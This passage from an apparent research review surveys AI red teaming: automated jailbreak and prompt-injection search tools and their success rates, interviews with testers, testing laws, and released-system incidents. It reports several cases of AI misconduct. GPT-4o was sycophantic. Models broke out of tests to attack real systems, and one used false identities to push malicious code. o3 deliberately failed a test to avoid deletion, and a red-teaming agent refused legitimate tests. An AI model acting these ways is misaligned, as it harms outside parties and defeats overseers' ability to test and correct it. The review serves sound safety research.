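A team can also give the attacker a description of each kind of harm and let it think of examples. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) took its descriptions from the 14 written policies behind Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The policies cover subjects such as privacy, defamation and elections. An attacking model read one policy at a time and wrote 20,000 prompts for each. The target answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as successful only if the judge scored all five replies as unsafe.

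Hu and colleagues measure three things besides the average success rate. Their coverage is

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L} I(\text{ASR}_{p,l} > 0.1)$$

where $P$ is the number of policies and $L$ the number of languages. The indicator $I$ is 1 if more than a tenth of the prompts for that policy and language succeed, after the removal of near-duplicates. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. Fidelity compares the attacks with real user prompts by how well a small language model predicts each, and a score of 1 would mean that it predicts both equally well.

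The table gives the results in English for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The first row shows the attacker before any training.

| Attacker | Policies above the 10% threshold, of 14 | Average success rate (%) | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on its successes | 13 | 56.2 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 12 | 52.5 | 346 | 0.436 |
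| Trained on varied successes and realistic wording | 12 | 48.4 | 321 | 0.506 |

Training the attacker on successes more than doubled its success rate but reduced the number of topics. Removing similar examples from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. Some of the gain in topics over the untrained attacker may come from having more successes to count, because Hu and colleagues used all available successes when a policy yielded fewer than 1,000.

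They also trained the attacker on the nine policies it could already break, then tested it on the other five. It passed the 10 per cent threshold on four of them, so some of what it learned carried over to new kinds of harm. But with more than about 3,000 training examples per policy, it did worse on the policies it hadn't trained on, because it overfitted to what worked on the first nine.

With a written policy, a team can add a new category by writing a paragraph instead of collecting hundreds of examples. However, the evidence comes from weak targets. Hu and colleagues also report success rates of 99.5 per cent on GPT-4o and 96.0 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models, but those figures are for a fixed list of 200 behaviours. For each behaviour, they tried the 30 most promising of 1,000 prompts and counted a success if at least one worked.

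### Sweeping a list of techniques

While the policies in Jailbreak-Zero list kinds of harm, AutoPI, the prompt-injection tool that Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026, works through a list of ways to construct an attack. The list has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, the program first tries one ready-made attack, then has a language model write an attack for every sub-technique. If none works, it rewrites each one three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. The program stops at the first success and makes at most $1 + 132 + 3\times132 = 529$ attempts per scenario.

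A second version skips the sweep and keeps refining the ready-made attack. The table compares both versions with two rival methods on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies that it builds in advance. The success rates are for equal amounts of computing, including training, but the technique counts come from runs in which the rival methods had more computing.

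| Search | Scenarios broken (%) | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9 | 31 | 78 |

The two AutoPI versions are the easiest to compare fairly because they use the same attacking model and judge. With 529 attempts each, refinement broke 67.0 per cent of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the sweep broke 42.9 per cent using 31. A buyer who compared only the success rates would therefore choose the version that found fewer kinds of weakness.

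AutoPI's lead over its rivals is less certain. It writes attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques, which could favour it. They reduced this problem by having a language model label each successful attack from its text, without showing it which program wrote the attack. When they compared 98 successes from each program, AutoPI's sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. PIMiner sometimes did as well or better on a measure that doesn't use the taxonomy.

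On a second benchmark, with 41 scenarios, the order reversed, and PIMiner and Climbing the Hill showed more techniques than AutoPI for the same number of successes. This is because they combine several techniques in one attack, while AutoPI usually uses one or two. However, those samples were very small, and even on AgentDojo the sweep led only once there were about 60 successes.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to break. AutoPI's sweep succeeded in six of 97 scenarios and the two rivals in five each. The ready-made attack had already succeeded in four, so the sweep added only two. The paper describes AutoPI's advantage over the adaptive rivals here as 20 to 50 per cent, but it amounts to one or two scenarios. Counting the techniques used in successful attacks is least informative for the models that are hardest to break.

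### Aiming at rare faults

A search can also start from the gaps in the examples a team already has. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, used this approach to train a monitor, a model that watches an AI agent and decides before each action whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. They classify a violation by what rule it broke, how the agent erred, what harm followed and where the pressure to misbehave came from. These four lists have 12, 10, 10 and 8 categories. Each round of red teaming enlarges the training set $D_k$:

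$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \text{Verify}\big(\text{Author}(P,\ F_k \cup \text{Gap}(D_k))\big)$$

$F_k$ is the set of cases the monitor got wrong, $\text{Gap}(D_k)$ is the set of categories with too few examples, and $P$ is a pool of goals, roles and tools. The program writes new cases for these errors and gaps and keeps those that pass a review. In total, Gu and colleagues added 512 unsafe cases, 328 aimed at the monitor's errors and 184 at gaps in the taxonomy. Each has a harmless twin that is identical up to the decisive step, where one detail differs, such as a permission or a recipient. The twin keeps the monitor from learning to stop everything that looks like the unsafe case.

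The share of training cases in which an agent misreported what had happened grew 7.9-fold, the share in which it lost track of the state of its task grew 3.6-fold, and the share involving pressure from its stored memory grew 2.7-fold. A large multiple may still be a small number of cases. When Gu and colleagues trained the monitor without the red-team cases, it let more harm through and stopped more harmless work.

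Two categories, environmental harm and faults in the policy that governs the agent, stayed almost empty even though both were on the list and the program was searching for gaps. GPT-5.6 wrote the cases, turned them into step-by-step records and reviewed them, so any kind of failure it was poor at generating could have been missed at all three stages. The grid's four lists allow 9,600 combinations, so the 512 cases can fill at most about 5 per cent of them, although many combinations would make little sense.

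### Random and expert-guided search

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared undirected search with human guidance on four companies' flagship models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. They tested the attacks with 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain.

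| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's advantage is larger than the raw counts suggest, because the expert made half as many attacks. For Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains more often than the random ones.

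Timm and colleagues then asked whether the expert had found different weaknesses from the random search. They ranked the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model by how often attacks succeeded, once for random search and once for the expert. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93, so the researchers conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective. However, the expert had to use the same building blocks and requests as the random search, so neither could have found a weakness that only other building blocks or requests would expose. The correlation also reflects the difference in attack success between Grok and Gemini, which would make the rankings agree somewhat even if the expert had found different weak domains within each model.

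The judge's errors limit how well the results can be compared between domains. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of harmless replies, but it missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks overall and 33 per cent in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every biological jailbreak, one that worked every time would score about 67 per cent and fall below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since the expert's attacks passed the threshold in biology ten times on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a domain may appear to have few universal jailbreaks partly because the judge misses more of the successful attacks there.

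The clean results for Claude and GPT also have limits. If the 1,000 random attacks are a fair sample, then by the rule of three up to 0.3 per cent of all combinations, or 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because of their cost. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the test a floor and says the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's own tools.

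### Agents that run the whole exercise

In all these experiments, researchers set up the search themselves, but Dreadnode's agent also does the setup. In the test described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, the agent chose among three attack methods and five ways of altering a prompt, and made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours.

The paper gives a success rate of 85 per cent, but its own results list 401 full jailbreaks, or 59.5 per cent, along with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The 85 per cent matches the 573 "findings", of which 152 had low severity. Full and partial successes total 421, exactly 152 fewer than the findings, so the 85 per cent apparently includes 152 refusals. A Kimi model from Moonshot AI both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so a misunderstanding of what counts as harm could affect both.

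Llama Scout was also an easy target. Even when the agent left the prompts unaltered, its attack methods had a reported success rate of 80 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that results on a mid-size open model from April 2025 are weak evidence about current frontier systems. A target on which almost any attack works is also a poor test of the agent, because good and bad choices of attack get similar results. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert testers. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its developers, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning and at new kinds of attack with few past examples to learn from.

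Dheekonda said that the agent sometimes refuses to build legitimate tests because the model running it judges the operator's aim to be harmful. This happens with subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, which is why the team used the Kimi model. The most serious hazards are therefore the most likely to go untested. If the final report shows only the failures found, readers can't distinguish a hazard the agent refused to test from one the target handled safely, so the report should also list refused tests.

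Refusals can also interfere with other steps in the process. Timm and colleagues used open models to check their harmful requests because closed models often refused. In the AutoPI study, a provider's safety filter blocked 5.2 per cent of the calls made to label successful attacks, and about a tenth of PIMiner's successes on AgentDojo were left out of the count.

### Categories that nobody listed

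Automated tools write the test cases, but people still decide what the cases are about. People wrote the 14 policies for Jailbreak-Zero and the categories that StepSafe is designed to fill. For the leaderboard, FAR.AI's staff divided each of the five domains into six subdomains by hand. People also set the judge's thresholds and must decide which of several hundred findings matter for a particular product.

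This partly answers the complaint that red teaming relies on hand-picked cases. A paragraph of policy can produce 20,000 prompts, many of which no tester would have thought of. But mistakes at this level also do more damage, because a team that forgets a policy loses every test that would have come under it, not just one.

If wills are missing from the legal chatbot's list, the attacker has no instruction to ask about them. If it asks by chance and the chatbot wrongly says that an unsigned will is valid, the judge may well score the reply as safe because it checks replies against the listed policies. In a grid, the attack has no cell, so the program might file it under family law and then discard it because that cell already contains a worse failure. More computing power wouldn't help, since the objective adds up results only over the categories in $C$.

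Some methods try to go beyond a fixed list. A novelty bonus requires a measure of distance but no categories. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards its Gemini 4 red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques, though it has not published a list of strategies or any coverage figures. They also describe ReTA, which rewards attacks that known techniques explain poorly. Such methods can extend the list of attacks, but the attacker's goal, and therefore the harm, is still fixed in advance. Extending the list of hazards would require a judge that can recognise a harm nobody had described to it.

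StepSafe's labelling rules are a modest step in that direction, because they let the labelling model mark a field "unknown" when the evidence supports none of the categories. A growing number of unknowns would be a reason to read those cases and perhaps add a category, but this would work only for cases that the judge had already recognised as unsafe.

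## Interviews and document reviews: how exercises are organised and reported

Before a red-teaming exercise begins, someone has to decide which hazards to test for, how long the testers get and who will see the results. Transcripts of attacks don't record the reasons for these decisions, so researchers have interviewed testers, observed public red-teaming events and read the laws that require testing.

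### Pressure inside organisations

For their study of red teaming in China, Ren and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Of the 17 people they interviewed, ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Serious findings at that stage require expensive changes, which gives managers a reason not to want them. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to save trouble later. Another tester's team got into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. Leaders were furious and ordered the attacks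 to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Ren and colleagues interpret this as resistance to unwelcome findings. That may be right, but the leaders could also have had a good reason to stop the attacks if the sensors were in use, and Ren and colleagues don't say whether they were.

Red teams were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

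Some testers had no say in which risks to look for. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of banned keywords, and each member checked only their own share. A tester of a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A team can cover such a list completely and learn very little, because a legal chatbot could avoid every banned word and still invent court deadlines. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did no more than it had to and aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators were then unlikely to single it out.

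Defenders sometimes see the list of risks before the test and strengthen the system against them. Managers then push the testers to find something new. One manager told testers to use their imagination because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. Fixing known problems early is good for users, but a clean result may then show only that the listed problems were fixed. If the chatbot's developers learn that the test will cover eviction deadlines, they may correct those and leave the same fault in place for claims about unpaid wages. The manager's instruction also assumes that engineers have fixed the old faults, and testers who follow it will not check whether they have.

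The automated attackers that do well in experiments had made little difference to the interviewees' work. Eleven had high hopes for these tools but didn't rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews took place before August 2025, and the tools have improved since.

Interviews can reveal how a test came to be narrow, which an audit of the prompts could not. Ren and colleagues didn't draw a random sample, though, so their interviews can't show how often this happens. Some interviewees may also have described the same workplace, since two gave the same role, team size and speciality. The interviews give mostly the testers' side of their disputes with managers, and some of the pressures, such as the government keyword lists, may be particular to China.

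### Researchers outside the companies

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people about red-teaming datasets, most of them academics. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the 60 others they invited.

Academics have more freedom to choose which risks to test, but their training influences the choice. Twenty of the 22 academics saw red teaming as a search through a vast range of possible prompts, so they valued success rates, coverage and variety. The other two, who had worked on detecting offensive or contradictory text, saw it as sorting replies into known categories. Few asked whom a harmful reply would hurt. Nineteen tested only single messages, though some of them thought conversations were more revealing.

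Outside researchers also depend on the companies whose models they test. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's laboratory because its research involved generating harmful content, which violated OpenAI's terms of use. Large exercises also produce more results than people have time to read. A competition organiser had more than two million chats to assess and said that hiring people to read them all wasn't feasible. Eight of the 22 used some human evaluation, but most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators.

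Even a careful reader may not know how to score a reply. One researcher was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A chatbot that advises tenants in several countries would raise the same problem, since the correct deadline depends on the country.

### What practitioners would change

In December 2024 the Georgetown centre CSET held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. The resulting article, CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), reports that participants knew of no established best practices. It also reports that when a company announces that it will red team a model for safety, people often mistake this for a promise that the model will be safe, although the exercise only attempts to measure how safe it is.

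The article suggests testing a version of the model without guardrails alongside the guarded one. This would show how much the guardrails contribute, which a test of the finished product alone can't show. The article also suggests counting how many characters or words testers must change to get a prompt past each version. That measure is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a short edit may take an expert a week to find.

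CSET also recommends testing whole systems. If the legal chatbot looks up statutes in an online database, testing the language model alone won't reveal what happens when the database returns a repealed law. A limited release to a small group of users could show the red team how people use the product. The article is less definite about how to make companies do any of this. Legal liability might encourage more thorough testing, but it wouldn't necessarily make companies publish the results, and companies liable for flaws they knew about might prefer not to record them.

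Practitioners agree more on what a published report should contain. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed another 17 practitioners, who wanted reports to include the threat model, details of the method, the harms found and enough information to fix them.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, questions whether red teaming should consist only of prompting a finished model. It draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events, and on observations of three public events. It points out that military and security teams also argue against the prevailing view and act out possible failures. In a pre-mortem, for instance, a team assumes that its plan has failed and works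 out what could have caused the failure. The designers of a chatbot that advises tenants could hold a pre-mortem before training the model. They might imagine a tenant who lost her home after following the chatbot's advice, and realise that the training data contains no local housing rules.

A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the job had always been to tell a company that it needed a risk assessment, not to attack models. The practitioner also thought that much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine checks they should have done before release. Several of these interviews date from 2023, when the practice was new, so they are better evidence of what red teaming left out than of what companies do now.

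### Public exercises

If company teams are too small or too close to the developers, companies can invite outsiders to take part. The best-known early attempt took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with White House support. Participants competed to produce 21 kinds of failure in models from eight developers. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) draws on fieldwork at the event and gives red teaming a limited role in identifying risks. The next year's event was closer to a real evaluation, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it less flashy and more procedural.

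Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, propose making such events a regular public service that a nonprofit or company would run with a government body. They argue that in-house teams may lack diversity, may know too much about the system, and tend to use the developer's own categories of harm. They describe three exercises from late 2024, all involving Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit where several of them worked.

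| Exercise | Testers | Systems tested | What testers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot with NIST | 457 adults living in the United States, online | Three language models | Harmful meal advice, faulty travel advice, film and TV spoilers |
| CAMLIS security conference | A team drawn from the 30 top scorers in the US pilot | Office software from four owners | Failures in six risk categories |
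| Singapore challenge | People in person and online, across nine countries | Language models | Bias in nine languages and cultures |

The Singapore exercise has the clearest advantage over an in-house team, because a company whose testers speak only English is unlikely to notice an insulting stereotype in another language. At the CAMLIS conference, testers had to judge whether the six risk categories were useful as well as work through them.

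It is unclear whether any of these exercises found harms that the companies had missed. Kennedy and colleagues describe the designs and say that the results were meaningful, but they don't list any failures or compare the results with the companies' own findings. For a fair comparison, each company would have to deposit a sealed list of known failures before the event, so that the organisers could count the failures that weren't on it. Without such a list, even a long record of successful attacks might contain nothing new to the company.

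Letting the public take part also doesn't remove the organisers' influence. The organisers chose the 21 kinds of failure at DEF CON and the three scenarios in the US pilot, one of which was about spoiling the plots of films. The pilot was a contest to produce as many failures as possible, and that kind of objective can encourage people, as it does software, to repeat whatever works. Singh and colleagues also object that the public tests systems only after companies have built them and has no part in deciding what to build. They do see value in such events as public education, and a tenant who has watched a chatbot invent a statute will probably check the next one it cites.

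### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers may choose to follow the code of practice, which lists four systemic risks, to demonstrate compliance.

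Regulation also influences which harms researchers look for. One of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, who assesses models against the Act's requirements, fixed 22 categories before testing began.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that regulators expect more from such tests than the tests can deliver. It reviews 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines, a vetoed Californian bill and AI companies' own safety frameworks. For each one, it considers what evidence the instrument accepts and whether an independent evaluator with the usual access could check the claims behind that evidence. It rates 16 of them amber, including Article 55, meaning that evaluators could check the claims only in part or with specially negotiated access. Three, including California's SB 53, are rated red because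 evaluators lack the access they would need. Only Singapore's AI Verify scheme is rated partly green, because it mostly deals with properties that outsiders can test, such as bias.

Their central argument is that if a model has a hidden objective and behaves well whenever it is tested, its transcripts will look the same as those of a model with no such objective. Kaur's likelihood ratio is then 1, however long the test runs.

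The argument is strongest for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose instead that one campaign in five would expose the concealing model and that no campaign would wrongly flag an honest one. A campaign that finds nothing then multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 0.8, so someone who put the probability at 10 per cent should lower it to about 8. Repeating the campaign would help only if a model that hid successfully the first time might be exposed the next time. Behavioural tests can therefore provide some evidence about whether a model has a hidden objective, but probably not much, and nobody has good figures for how often they expose a model that is hiding one.

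Seth and Sankarapu's survey of laws is less convincing than their logic. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They record the same kinds of accepted evidence for Article 55 and SB 53, yet rate one amber and the other red because of what they think each law presupposes. By their own account, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents promptly. They infer that the risk report is meaningful only if the developer can rule out hidden objectives. A regulator could reply that the law requires an honest account of the risks, not proof that there are none. Even so, a company might present a clean result as proof, and the law wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

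Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state what red teaming can and can't establish. They also propose that evaluators examine a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, a simple classifier trained on this activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They would require several kinds of internal evidence to agree, because a developer could train a model to pass any one check. Outside evaluators rarely have the access this requires. Seth and Sankarapu think secure computing environments can already handle some of these checks on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but not the full set on the largest models.

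Independent testing also requires evaluators who are independent of the companies they assess. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with those companies' staff. No institution accredits evaluators, and the criteria for accreditation are not settled. The paper suggests adding simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work, without telling them which cases are simulated, as a positive control on the evaluators. If a firm of evaluators regularly misses a planted fault in the legal chatbot, a regulator should give little weight to the firm's clean results on other systems.

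### What an imperfect exercise can still find

A late, badly planned exercise can still reveal an unknown fault. If a transcript shows the chatbot inventing a deadline and the result can be reproduced, it is just as good evidence when an intern produced it on the last afternoon before launch. Once developers know about the fault, they can fix it and test every later model for it. The organisers of the Singapore exercise, for example, used its data to help build new testing tools.

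This is a good reason to run imperfect exercises, provided that testers can follow up on what they notice. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered." One of the researchers in the dataset study collected real users' attempts to manipulate a chatbot and sorted them into six kinds of risk only afterwards, which left room for kinds he hadn't expected. The tester with several thousand sensitive terms could discover only that the chatbot repeated a term on the list, a risk that the people who compiled the list already knew about.

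## The record of released systems: failures found late, and attempts to act earlier

When testers miss a fault before release, users often find it. Occasionally the company then publishes an account of what it had tested and why that didn't prevent the problem. Readers can then ask whether the testing came too late or went wrong in some other way.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring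 the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual checks before such a release. Automated tests cover maths, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests deal mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, and a small number of real users try it. OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it doesn't say whether this update received any.

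None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. Yet the company's written rules for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers there were already studying emotional reliance. Some staff who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test scores were good and the trial users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

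The trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it recorded which version users preferred, and people tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. A larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely. One of the changes in the update, a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had the same weakness. OpenAI also suspects that several changes, each beneficial when tested alone, caused the problem in combination.

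People noticed the fault before release, so this case doesn't fit the charge of lateness very well. They had no test that could confirm their concern, and no rule that let concern alone stop a launch. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the other measures looked good.

### Models that left the test

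In 2026 several failures happened during the tests themselves. Testers were measuring how well models could break into computer systems, usually by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the models also attacked real systems. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the problem they were working on. The table covers the best-documented cases, including one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

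| Incident | How the models reached real systems | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | They broke out of an isolated test environment | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
| Three Anthropic incidents | The test environment had internet access by mistake | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
| A fourth Anthropic incident, from January | The same mistake | Anthropic found it in August |
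| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | AISI had deliberately allowed internet access | AISI reported it on 4 August |

Detection was slow in every case, taking several days at best and months at worst, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

Anthropic's four incidents occurred in evaluations that it regularly runs before releasing a model, so its own transcripts already contained evidence of the fault. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic explained in September that this review had missed some runs with internet access, including the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. If a test records only whether the model retrieved the data, its results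 don't show whether the model attacked a stranger's computer.

Anthropic also took time to understand the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The testers' list included milder forms of both faults, and Anthropic had reported these in earlier system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and results. But it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. At that rate, the chance of three clean runs in a row is under 1 per cent, so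 the fault would have been easy to find with the right scenario, though extra runs of the old scenarios might never have revealed it.

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 also went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it used false identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project.

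Testing before release is supposed to protect the public, but these tests put outsiders at risk. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during pre-release testing. A team planning such a test therefore has to treat the test itself as a hazard and monitor it while it runs. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the incident as having no real stakes.

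### Failures caught in time

Testing has also changed a release decision. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported such a large increase in capabilities that it decided not to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. Developers already tested for this hazard, and the remedy was simple because Anthropic could restrict access without repairing the model.

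An early warning can also be hard to act on. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that complies with harmful requests in a simulated influence campaign, and the model scored within the range for one of the company's harmful-manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough and the targets were simulated people.

Companies have little reason to publicise most of the faults they catch. If testers find that the legal chatbot invents deadlines and developers correct it the same week, there is no incident to report. The UK government says AISI works with companies to strengthen safeguards using its test findings, but the public doesn't get a list of every fault this work removed. Suppose testers catch 90 of a model's 100 faults and the company mentions five of them. The other ten reach users, and eight of those make the news.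 The public record then contains 13 faults, and testers missed 62 per cent of them, although they missed only 10 per cent of the model's faults overall.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. The fourth Anthropic incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The published cases are useful for seeing how failures got past the testers, but nobody can use them to calculate how often testing fails.

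### When a model suspects a test

A test can include the right scenario and still mislead if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note. The note said that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test. A team looking for dangerous chemical knowledge could mistake such a result for ignorance.

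UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), also gives this figure.

A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. But a figure this high makes the effect of suspicion hard to measure, because only about 40 in every thousand runs would be without suspicion and so available for comparison.

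A simple calculation shows why the difference could matter. If $s$ is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, $h_1$ is its harm rate in those runs and $h_0$ is its harm rate in the others, the overall rate is

$$h = s\,h_1 + (1-s)\,h_0$$

Suppose a model causes harm in 1 per cent of the runs where it suspects a test and 10 per cent of those where it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of test runs, testers would measure a harm rate of about 1.4 per cent. If it suspected a test with only a tenth of real users, the rate in use would be 9.1 per cent. These harm rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the model's system card for this gap. According to the card, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per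 cent of audit transcripts, but the card gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in which models ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did, so part of the fall might reflect better recognition of tests.

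Suspicion probably doesn't explain all of it. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 per cent in the same scenarios, far below Mythos 5.1, yet the two models had almost the same awareness scores (36 and 35 per cent) in the audits cheema discusses. Those audits used different scenarios, so the comparison is only suggestive. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in reconstructions of the AISI incident because of training or because they recognised the test.

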